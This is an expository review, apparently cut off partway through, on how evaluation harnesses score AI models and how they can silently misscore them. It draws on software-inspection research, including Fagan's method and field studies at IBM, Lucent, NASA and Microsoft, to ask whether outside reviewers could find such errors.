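# Outside reviewers and errors in AI evaluation code: what research on software inspection predicts

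## How evaluation harnesses work and how a Fagan inspection is run

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do or how it tends to behave. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the result is usually a single figure, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Companies quote these figures when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare methods. Software does most of the marking, and a mistake in that software can make the figure wrong even when the run finishes normally and no warning appears.

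In a software inspection, people with set roles go through a program together, without running it, and list its defects. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the early 1970s, and NASA still lists inspections and peer reviews as recommended practice for software that affects safety or the success of a mission. Nobody appears to have measured directly whether the method would work on AI evaluation software when the inspectors are outsiders, meaning competent programmers who know nothing about AI testing. The research on software inspection is the nearest evidence, and interpreting it requires some idea of what evaluation software does and what Fagan's inspectors did.

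### One test item, from file to percentage

A benchmark consists of tasks, reference answers and scoring rules. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on those tasks, scores its answers and reports the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, stress the difference because a sound benchmark still gives unreliable results when fragile software runs it. They used the documentation of 57 harnesses to draw up a common sequence of five stages, which they call provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. An item from an invented arithmetic benchmark can illustrate all five: "A theatre sells 28 tickets at $45 each. How much money does it take in?"

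During provisioning, or setup, the user installs the harness and the libraries it depends on, and supplies access keys for the model and the data. Faults at this stage tend to be obvious and so get fixed, since something like a missing library stops the run.

During specification, the harness loads the model, or connects to the server that runs it, and reads the benchmark file. For the theatre item, the file holds the question and the reference answer, 1260. The harness also needs a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, which often contains an instruction about format and a few worked examples before the real question. This step involves small choices that are easy to miss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to run more cheaply, describes one in lm_eval, a widely used harness. When a user asked for the prompt to follow the model's chat format,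 the harness also put each worked example in its own conversation turn, although the user had not set an option to do that, so the model received a prompt arranged differently from the one the user intended.

Execution is the call to the model. Most harnesses send the items in batches and store the replies. Suppose the model correctly replies, "Each ticket costs $45 and there are 28 of them, so the theatre takes in $1,260."

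Assessment comes next, and it involves a computation that people outside the field may not expect. The harness has a sentence and needs a number. Something has to pull the answer out of the text before anything can compare it with the reference. Here is a scorer that a busy programmer might write in the language Python:

```
numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", reply)
answer = numbers[-1]
correct = (answer == target)
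```

The first line collects every unbroken run of digits in the reply. The second keeps the last run, on the reasonable assumption that models state their answer at the end. The third compares it with the reference answer. For the theatre item, the first line collects 45, 28, 1 and 260, because the comma in "1,260" splits the number in two. The scorer keeps 260, compares it with 1260 and marks the correct reply wrong.

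Suppose the benchmark has 200 items and the model answers 150 correctly, but 30 of those answers have a comma in the final number. The true score is 75%, but the harness credits only 120 replies and reports 60%. A second model that answers 140 items correctly and never writes commas gets its true score of 70%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Stripping commas from the reply before the search fixes the fault.

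A reply with no digits would crash this scorer at its second line, and someone would probably notice. The comma causes a silent error, a defect that produces a plausible score and no error message. Zhao and colleagues argue that harnesses are prone to silent errors because an evaluation produces an average, whereas ordinary software tests pass or fail, and a fault may show up only as a modest shift in that average.

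The last stage, reporting, puts the average into a table, dashboard or public ranking, where the individual replies are usually no longer visible. Zhao and colleagues found that 96.5% of the 57 harnesses compute averages or similar statistics, 22.8% attach any measure of uncertainty to them, and 8.8% raise an alert when a score drops between runs. An error bar would not have exposed the comma problem. The usual 95% interval around a score of 60% on 200 items runs from about 53% to 67% and excludes the true score, because it covers only chance variation in the choice of items and is calculated as if the marking were right.

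### How far the scorer alone can move a score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, writes the whole chain as nested functions. Slightly simplified, it reads:

*S* = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

From the inside out, *D* is the dataset, *P* turns it into prompts, *I* runs the model *m* on those prompts, *E* extracts and scores the answers, *A* aggregates them, and *S* is the published score. A researcher can test how *E* affects *S* by saving the model's replies and changing only *E*. Any change in *S* then comes from the harness, because the replies are the same.

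*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that experiment on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems like the theatre item. The model Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 questions once, and three extraction rules were then applied to the same stored replies. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash marks, the format of the benchmark's own reference answers, gave 87.87%. A looser rule based on certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%.

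An error similar to the invented comma example has also been documented. lm_eval has a strict and a flexible rule for extracting GSM8K answers, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compares them on 1,000 replies from a small model. The strict rule discarded 617 replies, 336 of which a separate extractor judged correct. In those 336, the model had written a dollar sign before the number, which the strict rule did not allow. Accuracy on the same replies was 23.2% with the strict rule and 56.6% with the flexible one.

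The loose rule caused problems in one experiment, and the strict rule did in the other. A reviewer therefore cannot judge an extractor by how strict it looks. The reviewer also needs some familiarity with what models write, which can come from reading a page of real replies but not from reading the code.

Not every such difference is a mistake. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a developer's report on its own models, says the company built a private harness because the parsers in open-source ones may miss correct answers over formatting. That is a fair complaint, though a developer also benefits when the parser is lenient with its models. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the company's harness takes the model's most probable next token. If that token is not one of the four answer letters, the harness uses the letter the model rates most probable. A stricter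 harness would mark the same response wrong. The two rules measure different things, and a reader can't tell from the code which one the benchmark's makers intended. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a comparison of three MMLU implementations that gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, and their harnesses leave more room for this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists the decisions involved: what input the model gets at each step, how the harness parses and carries out its tool calls, when it retries after a failure, how it shortens a long history, and when it stops. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one such setup and 55.4% in another. Neither figure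 is an error, so a reviewer of this sort of code must first separate errors from many legitimate choices.

### Fagan's procedure

Fagan moved from hardware engineering to software in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls that an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts, so he had teams of engineers read through hardware designs before production, and they found many defects that exhaustive testing had missed. He tried the same thing on an operating-system project at IBM, despite ridicule from colleagues, and adjusted the method over three and a half years. He described it in his 1976 article *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which he later called a partial overview, too short to describe the whole process. IBM's 1977 manual, *Inspections in Application Development*, supplies much of the missing detail.

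The article describes inspections at several points in a project. The code inspection, the most relevant here, takes place after the code compiles cleanly and before anyone tests it. The five operations and Fagan's rates for systems programming (such as writing operating systems) are as follows.

| Operation | Who takes part | Rate for code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Whole team | Not necessary | Explain the work |
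| Preparation | Each member alone | 125 lines an hour | Understand the work |
| Inspection meeting | Whole team | 150 lines an hour | Find errors |
| Rework | The programmer | 16 hours per 1,000 lines | Correct the errors |
| Follow-up | Moderator, with the programmer | None given | Confirm that every problem is resolved |

In the overview, the designer explains to the others what the program is for and how its parts fit together. Fagan's table lists this step as unnecessary for code because, according to IBM, the people who inspect the code have normally inspected its design already. Outside reviewers have not inspected the design, and Fagan notes that a repeat inspection may need a fresh overview when new people have joined the project. A team made up entirely of newcomers would seem to need one even more.

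To prepare, each member studies the documents alone and tries to understand the intent and logic of the program. Members find some errors then, but in Fagan's experience far fewer than in the meeting. They also study a ranking of the most common error types in recent inspections and checklists of clues to those errors. According to the IBM manual, people probably can't prepare usefully for more than four hours a day.

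At the meeting, one member paraphrases the material aloud while the rest follow and interrupt. According to the IBM manual, the reader should not be the author, whose interpretation could unintentionally cover up an error, and for code is usually the designer. The team goes over every line and every branch. When someone raises a question, the team discusses it only until they recognise an error. The moderator records the error, its type and whether it is major or minor, and the reading resumes. Members are not supposed to look for solutions. Fagan held that a team works best with a single objective, and in 2002 he still maintained that adding even one more significantly reduced the number of defects found.

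He also observed that most teams find fewer errors after about two hours and recover after doing different work for a while, so he advised sessions of no more than two hours and at most two sessions a day. At 150 lines an hour, a two-hour session covers 300 lines. A program of 1,000 lines therefore takes four sessions over two days, on top of eight hours of preparation for each member. "Lines" means instructions and declarations, not comments.

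Fagan called these rates conservative and warned that other kinds of programming go faster. On a business application at the insurer Aetna, inspectors covered 709 lines of code an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. A harness is probably closer to a business application than to a 1970s operating system, since much of it moves text and records. But one line of modern Python can do the work of many lines in the older languages, as the scorer's first line does, so neither pair of rates can safely be applied to a harness.

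The moderator should finish the written report within a day. The programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks that every item on the list has been resolved. If the corrections change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

### Who sits at the table

Fagan's team has four members: a moderator, the designer of the program, the coder who wrote it, and a tester who writes or runs its tests. He considered four a good size and thought the team should be larger only when the code connects to other programs whose programmers might be useful to include.

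Fagan's remarks about outsiders concern the moderator, who must be a competent programmer but "need not be a technical expert on the ..." He adds that choosing a moderator from an unrelated project is usually an advantage because it supports objectivity and the integrity of the inspection. Brief special training also helps the moderator.

The other three roles go to people close to the work, and even the substitutes mostly know something about the area. If one person both designed and coded the program, that person takes the designer's role, and someone who has coded a related or similar program takes the coder's. If the same person also tested it, another coder, preferably with testing experience, takes the tester's role.

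The 1976 article offers little support for review by outsiders alone. Fagan's moderator is an outsider who runs the meeting, paces it and keeps the record, but three other people at the meeting understand the program. For installations where a project may consist of one or two people, the IBM manual allows a team of a moderator, the author and one or two inspectors from other projects. This is the closest either document comes to an outside inspection, and the author is still present to answer technical questions. Inspectors from other projects in the same building may also share the author's programming language, conventions and line of business, while an outsider reading a published harness may share none of these.

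One remark in the manual favours outsiders. The manual includes a training exercise with a faulty COBOL program and its design documents, and IBM reports that people with programming experience but none in COBOL had used the exercise "with little difficulty." The manual does not record how many faults they found, but IBM evidently did not require fluency in the language to take part.

### What the checklists ask

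Fagan wrote that people "have to be taught or prompted" to find errors, and he used checklists to prompt them. The questions for code include whether a test checks the correct condition (for example, that a switch is on rather than off), whether it uses the correct variable, and whether a call to another module passes all the parameters it should. The design checklist includes questions about whether counters start at the right value, 0 or 1, and whether character strings are complete with all their delimiters. IBM's manual has longer lists for four programming languages. One question on its COBOL list is whether the program tests or sets the proper number of characters within a field. A very similar question would catch the comma in the theatre item.

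Answering questions like these takes programming skill and patience. Others on the same lists cannot be answered from the code alone: whether the code does what the design specified, and whether the design is correct and complete.

Fagan's article includes a sample error list from an inspection of a small program that checks records, and the list contains both sorts of error. In one entry, the program copies the wrong bytes of a date into the year field. In another, a routine runs one time too few. A careful stranger could find either. In the final entry, the inspectors noted that the design should allow for a full stop in a surname. To find that problem, someone had to know that such names exist, which no rule of programming would have told them, and see that the program would mishandle them. The inspectors classed this fault as minor, and it is the same fault as an extraction rule that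 does not allow for a dollar sign.

The checklists came from records of past errors. Fagan advised a group starting out to inspect a representative piece of code, sort the errors by type, origin, cause and telltale signs, and write its checklist from the result. An outside team new to harnesses would have no such records and would have to borrow another group's. In his 2002 history, Fagan says he eventually dropped checklists because many items were mechanical faults that tools could find, and he wanted people to concentrate on defects that would otherwise surface in testing or in front of a customer.

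### Errors are departures from something

Fagan's 1976 article defines an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents a program from attaining "expected or previously specified results." Fagan adds that departures from the specification clearly count. He requires the higher-level documents, including the design and logic specifications, to be in the room during the inspection. According to the IBM manual, the team at a code inspection usually compares the code with the detailed design statement by statement. Fagan's later definition ties defects even more closely to documents. It defines a defect as a failure to meet the exit criteria, the written conditions that a piece of work must satisfy before the next stage begins.

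A Fagan inspection is therefore largely a comparison of two texts, so even someone who has never heard of a benchmark can notice that the code does not match the document. Suppose the arithmetic benchmark's scorer has been repaired, but the server fails on 20 of the 200 items and the model returns nothing for them. The harness divides the 150 correct answers by the 180 replies received and reports 83.3%. If the benchmark's paper states that unanswered items count as wrong, the result should be 75%, and any attentive programmer with the paper at hand can find the defect. Without the paper, the calculation looks reasonable, and the reviewer would have to know how people in the field treat failed calls, or think to ask.

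The outcome thus depends on whether there is a reference document, meaning a specification, formula or paper that a reviewer can check the code against. IBM's projects routinely produced such documents because they could not move from one phase to the next without them. Research software often has only a paper that describes the method in a few sentences and may not cover the point in question. The only standard left is then "expected" results, which have to come from somebody's knowledge.

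### Measuring what an inspection finds

Fagan's measure of success is error detection efficiency:

detection efficiency = (errors found by the inspection ÷ total errors in the product before the inspection) × 100

If an inspection with an efficiency of 50% finds ten errors in a module, about ten more remain. Nobody knows the total number of errors at the time of the inspection, so the investigator waits, counts the errors that turn up later in testing and use, and adds them to those the inspection found. The 82% that Fagan reports for Aetna comes from such a count, which covered testing and six months of use.

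The shortcut is tolerable for an operating system or an insurance program, because errors there often cause noticeable failures. Silent errors in a harness may never do so. Suppose an inspection finds ten defects and five more surface over the following year. The inspection's efficiency appears to be 67%, but if another ten defects remain undetected, it was really 40%. Figures from ordinary software may therefore overstate how well inspection finds silent errors. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting a known number of errors in a program before inspection, but they then have to guess what natural errors look like.

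### Five kinds of knowledge

The 1976 article describes inspectors mainly by their roles, and later work on reading strategies mostly did the same. In a thesis on software inspection and comprehension, Cooper (2010) found that these strategies generally ignored differences between inspectors, even though the same guidance may affect two people differently. Fagan wrote in 2002 that success depends on the individual capability of each team member, but he did not say what that capability consists of. For evaluation code, it helps to divide capability into five parts, because an outsider has some of them and lacks others.

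Every outside reviewer, by definition, knows how to program. Programming knowledge is enough to see that the pattern in the theatre scorer stops at a comma, provided the reviewer thinks of commas.

A good programmer may have no practice in inspection, which involves reading at a steady pace, preparing before the meeting, using a list of likely errors and leaving repairs for later. This practice is the easiest of the five to supply, if Fagan was right that the training for moderators can be brief.

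Someone familiar with the codebase knows which settings switch on others and which functions are still in use. For example, a few lines in a configuration file cause the altered chat format in lm_eval, and a person who reads only the scorer will never see them. Outsiders start with none of this knowledge, but they can get some of it from an overview by the author and learn more by reading the code.

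Evaluation knowledge means knowing how people test AI models: how the wording of a prompt affects the reply, how to extract answers from free text, what happens when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, and how to analyze scores statistically. Reviewers with this background will immediately question a line of code that drops failed calls, but outsiders will do so only if a document or checklist gives them a reason to.

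Subject knowledge is knowledge of whatever the benchmark tests. Anyone can multiply 28 by 45 and confirm that the reference answer to the theatre item is right. But if the item asked which mutation makes a virus resistant to a drug, and the file listed the wrong one, the harness could run exactly as specified and still mark correct replies wrong. A programmer could read every line of the harness without finding the error, while a virologist who cannot program would need only the question and the reference answer to spot it.

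## Field studies of inspection and code review in companies

Most published results on inspection in companies come from reviewers who worked close to the product. A few studies also recorded the performance of colleagues from other projects or of people reading a file for the first time. These partial outsiders still knew their employer's habits and usually its line of business, advantages that a stranger reading a published evaluation harness would lack.

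### Fagan's figures from IBM and Aetna

Fagan supported his method with results from two kinds of project. At IBM, three programmers designed part of a large operating-system component and 13 coded it. Teams inspected the whole design, then the whole code, and then checked that the programmers had carried out their plan for unit tests, which test one piece of a program at a time. Coding productivity was 23% higher than without inspections, even counting the hours spent on inspecting and correcting. Per 1,000 lines of code, the design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours and the code inspection saved 51, while the check on unit tests took 20 hours more than it saved.

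People may work harder when they know that someone is studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. To check whether this explained the productivity gain, Fagan took a random sample of ordinary work after inspections had become routine and found that productivity was still 22% above the old level.

He also compared the inspected code with code that had gone through a walk-through, a looser meeting led by the code's author, where people discuss alternative designs as well as errors. Both were then tested in equivalent ways to count the errors the reviews had missed, and the inspected code had 38% fewer per 1,000 lines. The two reviews covered different code, so differences in authors or difficulty could explain part of the gap.

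According to Fagan, inspections in one systems project found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development, and found them before anyone ran the code. He also described a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, which two programmers wrote and three to five people inspected. The inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and unit testing found another eight. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted.

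Both detection figures combine the design inspection with the code inspection. Fagan notes that in the systems project, each inspection alone found less than 66% of the errors. A reviewer of a published harness normally has only the code, so even one as skilled as IBM's inspectors should expect to find a smaller share of the errors than the combined figure.

The denominators for this measure always include only errors that somebody reported. The six months without a reported error at Aetna could mean that the program had few errors left or that nobody noticed the ones that remained.

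Fagan had invented the method, worked for the company that promoted it and chose which projects to describe. His source for the Aetna results is an IBM marketing newsletter. This doesn't mean the figures are false, and he warned that they only illustrated what IBM had achieved in sample testing. But a disappointing trial would have been less likely to be published, so the 82% is best read as what inspection achieved on a good occasion. Nearly twenty years later, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspections were effective but considered their economics uncertain, and they saw "a disturbing pattern" in how people had evaluated the methods.

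### The Lucent experiment

The same three researchers and Carol Toman tested inspection formats on a live project between June 1994 and December 1995, using random assignment (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*). They worked with a team at Lucent Technologies that was building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for the developers of a telephone switching system. During the study, the team wrote more than 55,000 lines of new C++ and held 88 inspections.

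The reviewers came from a pool of 11 developers, six of whom were building the compiler and five of whom worked on other projects. All had been with the organisation for at least five years and had received inspection training, but few had much experience with C++.

Siy joined the team to run the study. Whenever a unit of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, he randomly chose its reviewers and inspection format. The formats differed in the number of reviewers besides the author (one, two or four) and in whether one or two teams inspected the unit. When there were two teams, some authors had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started, and others had to wait until both teams had finished. Reviewers searched for defects alone and then met with the author. They had no checklists or technical roles, a large departure from Fagan's procedure.

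| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, repair in between | Two teams, no repair in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 inspections | 5 | 18 |
| Two | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| Four | 13 | Not tried | Not tried |

Some of the samples are small because the researchers had promised to drop any format that threatened the project. At the start of 1995 they dropped the single-reviewer format because one reviewer found too little. They also dropped both formats that required repairs between reviews, because code authors said these doubled their work.

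Two reviewers found more defects than one, but using four did not increase the number found. Two reviewers working as separate one-person teams found about as many defects as two on the same team. Repairing the code between sessions brought no reliable gain, and with two-person teams it doubled the median wait before the last meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. Total hours rose with the number of reviewers. Across all formats, the median inspection took 22 person-hours and found 12 defects per 1,000 lines.

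Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because reviewers seldom found the same defects (the median overlap was zero). Each member of a four-person team found about as many defects as each member of a pair, so four people should have brought roughly twice as many to the meeting. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at the meeting, and they suspected that some of those issues were real defects. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only 13 four-person inspections and the units varied a great deal. The experiment is good evidence against relying on one reviewer but weaker evidence for stopping at two, especially if an outside team were to submit its findings separately, with no meeting to reject them.

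The lack of overlap also defeated an attempt to estimate how many defects the reviewers had missed. The researchers tried capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. In its simplest form, the estimate is

total defects ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If one reviewer finds ten defects, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The formula gives no estimate when the lists have no defects in common. This happened often at Lucent, so the researchers abandoned the method and compared formats by defects found per 1,000 lines. The experiment can show which format found more defects, but not what share of all defects each found, so its results can't be compared with Aetna's 82% detection efficiency. When two reviewers of the same code find entirely different defects, there are probably many more that neither has found, unless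 the two were looking for different things.

### Which reviewers found the defects

Changing the format had little effect, yet the number of defects found varied widely between inspections. To explain this variation, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, fitted a regression model to the same 88 inspections. The size of the code unit accounted for about 16% of the variation, and the part of the compiler it belonged to for about 12%. The presence of two particular reviewers, labelled B and F, accounted for another 18%. Team size, number of sessions and repair policy together accounted for about 2%, and roughly half of the variation remained unexplained.

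The figure for the two reviewers is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked B and F from the 11 reviewers after seeing whose presence best predicted the results. The effect of the part of the compiler is also hard to separate from the effect of who wrote it. For example, one programmer wrote 17 of the 19 units in the part where reviewers found the fewest defects. Even so, who read the code clearly mattered far more than how the readers were organised.

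B and F were both building the compiler. The researchers did not formally compare the six compiler developers with the five from other projects, but their examples of reviewers who found few true defects when reading alone include all five from other projects and only one from the compiler team. Of the five from other projects, two raised few issues of any kind, two raised many issues that the meetings mostly rejected, and one raised many that mostly concerned style and maintainability.

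This is the closest these field studies come to comparing insiders with competent colleagues from elsewhere, and the colleagues did worse. Siy drew reviewers at random, so the colleagues probably didn't just get cleaner code. But there were only five of them, and some may have been weaker reviewers. The meetings may also have rejected some valid issues, since the code's author took part and an objection from someone who doesn't know the project may be easier to dismiss.

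The experiment provides even less evidence about teams without any insider. Excluding the author, the regular pool had ten people, five from the compiler project and five from other projects. A random pair would include nobody from the compiler project about 22% of the time, and a random team of four only about 2% of the time. Even those teams would have had the author there to explain the code.

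### What kinds of defect reviews find

Of all the issues recorded at meetings on the Lucent compiler, 18% were what the study calls true defects, which violated a requirement or the design or made the program inefficient. Another 60% led only to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. The yields above count only the true defects.

Other studies have found a similar mix. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the defects did not affect the program's visible behavior, and correcting them only made the code easier to understand or modify. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same proportion among more than 1,400 changes made during reviews in two open-source projects. At Lucent the share was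 77%, excluding issues that needed no change.

These proportions do not show that reviewers are bad at finding functional errors, because programmers have often removed some of those errors by running their code before a review. Running the code does not reveal problems such as confusing variable names. The proportions do matter when interpreting a count of defects, which also depends on how a defect is defined. Mäntylä and Lassenius found three definitions in the literature on code review. The narrowest covers only code that makes the program fail or give unsatisfactory results. A broader one covers incorrect code whether or not it ever causes a failure, and the broadest, which they used, covers any departure from quality that the review team agrees on. If an outside team used the broadest definition and reported 40 defects in a harness, about ten might concern the program's behaviour, and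 perhaps only some of those would change a score.

Outsiders could easily produce the other 30, since spotting duplicated code or an unclear name mostly takes programming knowledge. A long list of findings is therefore poor evidence that a review has found the silent errors. Software could also do part of the work. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) examined 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven open-source projects. They judged that tools could have accurately detected 38% of them, 22% with existing tools and another 16% with new rules that would be easy to write. Someone commissioning an outside review would do well to run such tools first and save the reviewers' time for questions that need judgement.

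Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was still the main motive for reviewing, but reviews had less to do with defects than practitioners expected.

### NASA's records and a study of reviewers' experience

NASA recommends that its inspection teams limit their size, meeting length and pages covered per hour. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) examined whether inspections that kept to these limits found more defects. It used records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, many of them incomplete, covering requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. The inspections were not randomly assigned, and the results show that such records can mislead.

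| Recommended limit | Average defects, limit followed | Average defects, limit not followed | Defects per page when followed | Defects per hour of effort when followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 14.0 (276 inspections) | 7.0 (445) | Lower | Lower |
| Meeting of less than two hours | 7.1 (644) | 23.6 (36) | Lower | Higher |
| Pages per hour | 13.8 (138) | 6.5 (489) | Higher | Lower |

Teams of the recommended size found twice as many defects per inspection but fewer per page, possibly because managers gave larger teams longer documents, which contain more defects. That would also explain why NASA's records appear to favour larger teams, while the Lucent experiment, which assigned team sizes at random, found no gain from teams larger than two.

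The result for meeting length contradicts the recommendation, since the 36 inspections with longer meetings found more than three times as many defects. But a document with many defects takes longer to discuss. In their follow-up at Lucent, Porter and colleagues also found that longer meetings were associated with more defects found (a correlation of 0.57). They left meeting length out of their model because finding defects could lengthen a meeting, as well as the reverse. Some of NASA's data was also wrong, because certain centres had entered the combined hours of everyone present as the length of the meeting. Shull and Seaman corrected these entries and discarded any remaining meeting longer than four hours, but the pattern did not change.

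Slow reading looks like the most promising of the three recommendations, because teams that followed it found more defects per page and more in total. Even here, slow reading may not be the cause, since a difficult document could both slow readers down and contain more defects. In the inspections held since 1995, teams that kept to the reading-pace limit found an average of 4.4 defects in total and those that did not found 4.1, which was not a significant difference.

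The analysis covers only factors that the organiser of an inspection can set, which do not include the reviewers' knowledge. Mithas, Subramanyam and Krishnan (2001) studied that knowledge in the field in *Determinants of Inspection Effectiveness in Software Development*, using inspections of documents ranging from project plans and requirements to code. In the early stages of development, teams with a larger proportion of reviewers experienced in the domain found more defects and were more likely to find severe ones. In the later stages, programming experience was also associated with both.

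Domain experience may still matter when outsiders review a harness, even though they know programming and code comes late in development. The code often contains decisions that a company would have settled much earlier in a requirements document, such as whether an unanswered question counts as wrong. If nobody wrote the requirements down, a code review is the first chance to question them, and the 2001 study suggests that domain experience helps most with such questions.

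The study is weak evidence, however. It is a six-page conference paper, and Mithas and colleagues call their results preliminary. Managers may also have assigned their most experienced people to the riskiest documents, where anyone would have found more defects and more serious ones.

### First-time reviewers at Microsoft

Most companies today use modern code review, which is lighter than Fagan's inspections. A programmer submits a change through a tool, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the programmer revises the change until the reviewers approve it. The reviewers usually don't meet, and they read the changed files rather than the whole program.

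These tools store every comment, which makes very large studies possible. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, analysed about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, including Office and Bing. They first interviewed seven developers, who rated 145 comments on their own code. Using what they learned, they classified another 844 comments themselves, then trained a program to label the rest as useful or not useful. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed anything within one line of the comment and on how people had marked the discussion, for example as "resolved" or "won't fix". It rated 65.5% of all comments useful.

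Only 32% to 37% of comments from reviewers who had never reviewed the file before were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% from those who had reviewed it at least once. The useful share rose until about the fifth review of a file, then levelled off at between 70% and 80%. Reviewers who had changed the file before also made a higher share of useful comments than those who hadn't, but the difference was smaller (71% compared with 60% in Bing, and 63% compared with 62% in the Exchange email server). New employees also made fewer useful comments in their first months, and in four of the five projects they improved over the first year.

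Bosu and colleagues judged usefulness from the code author's point of view, so the large gap between first-time and returning reviewers doesn't mean that first-time reviewers find half as many defects. A comment about indentation could count as useful, while a question that a reviewer asked to understand the code did not. The researchers suggest that first-time reviewers ask more of these questions and also report more problems that do not exist. Both waste a busy developer's time. In a review of a harness, though, a question such as "Why does this line skip replies that contain an error?" may expose a silent error, and the classifier would probably have marked it as not useful unless someone then changed the code. The Microsoft figures may therefore understate how well newcomers find errors.

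The figures could also make reviewers look better than they are, because they cover only the comments reviewers made and leave out the defects they missed. A reviewer who misses ten errors and makes one sensible remark about a variable name has a usefulness rate of 100%.

About a quarter of the comments in the study came from people outside the code author's team, and in all five projects these were slightly more often useful than teammates' comments, by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. This seems to contradict the Lucent findings, in which developers from other projects did poorly. The difference may lie in how the reviewers were chosen. Siy drew names at random, whereas a Microsoft programmer may well ask someone from another team because that person knows the code. If so, both results are consistent with the idea that knowing the particular code matters more than belonging to the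 team.

The levelling off after five reviews suggests that people can get to know unfamiliar code fairly quickly, which may encourage anyone who wants to hire outsiders. But part of the improvement could come from selection. Colleagues may stop asking for reviews from people whose first comments didn't help, so those who reach a fifth review would have been better from the start.

Other explanations are just as hard to rule out with these records. Comments were less useful when a change involved many files, and large changes may also be the most likely to include files that a reviewer has never seen. Programmers may act more readily on comments from someone whose judgement they already trust, which would raise that reviewer's usefulness rate even if the advice was no better. A programmer who has reviewed a file several times has usually also learned more about the product, the company's conventions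 and the purpose of the code. With 1.5 million comments, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample doesn't help separate these influences.

The distinction matters for a harness because an outsider would lack knowledge of the codebase, of AI evaluation and of the benchmark's subject. Microsoft's first-time reviewers were new to a file, but most of them presumably understood what the product was for. The code's author could explain some of the codebase in an overview lasting an hour or two, but the other two subjects take much longer to learn. To find out which gap causes reviewers to miss the most defects, researchers would have to give the same code, containing known errors, to reviewers who differ in only one kind of knowledge.

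## Controlled experiments on reviewers' background and domain knowledge

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on code, but researchers have run similar ones on requirements documents, which state what a program must do, and design documents, which describe how its parts will do it. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, re-examined inspection experiments at NASA and at universities in the United States and Brazil to see what kind of person found the most defects. In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted defects in the documents and kept a list of them, adding any real ones that inspectors found. They could therefore count the defects each inspector missed, which the Lucent researchers could not do.

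### The gap between the best and worst inspectors

In the NASA experiments, held at the Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, professional developers inspected requirements documents for two NASA systems that involved a lot of mathematics and for two everyday ones, a cash machine and a parking garage. On one of the NASA documents in 1995, the weakest inspector found 6% of the known defects and the strongest found 93%. The range was 13% to 86% on the other NASA document, 18% to 68% for the parking garage and 7% to 55% for the cash machine.

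Only 13 or 14 people read each document, some using NASA's usual method and some a newer one, and the gap between the best and worst readers in any group exaggerates the typical difference. Still, these readers were all professional developers at one site. Anyone hiring outside reviewers should therefore expect large differences between people with similar CVs, and might learn more from testing candidates on a short program with planted errors than from asking about their experience.

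The wide range also makes small experiments hard to interpret. In a group of six, one exceptional inspector can raise the average by ten percentage points, and the researcher may then attribute the increase to whatever the group's members had in common.

How easy a document is to understand may matter as much as who inspects it. In 1994, no inspector found more than 40% of the defects in either NASA document. The researchers concluded that the texts were hard to understand and rewrote them, and a year later the best inspectors found 86% and 93%. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the clearer text plausibly helped people find more errors.

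### Domain knowledge with and without a reference document

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field that a program serves, such as banking for cash machine software. For an evaluation harness, it would include knowledge of evaluation and of the subject being tested.

Carver started from older studies. Researchers at AT&T had observed in 1986 that requirements inspectors have no earlier document to check against, so they must rely on their knowledge of the domain. Design inspectors can check the design against the requirements, and code inspectors can check the code against the design. In *Detailed Product Knowledge is not a Prerequisite for an Effective Formal Software Inspection* (1994), Dow and Murphy examined whether NASA could widen its pool of inspectors to include people who did not know the product. According to Carver, they found that such people brought a fresh perspective when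 they had a reference document, or "oracle", including when they inspected code.

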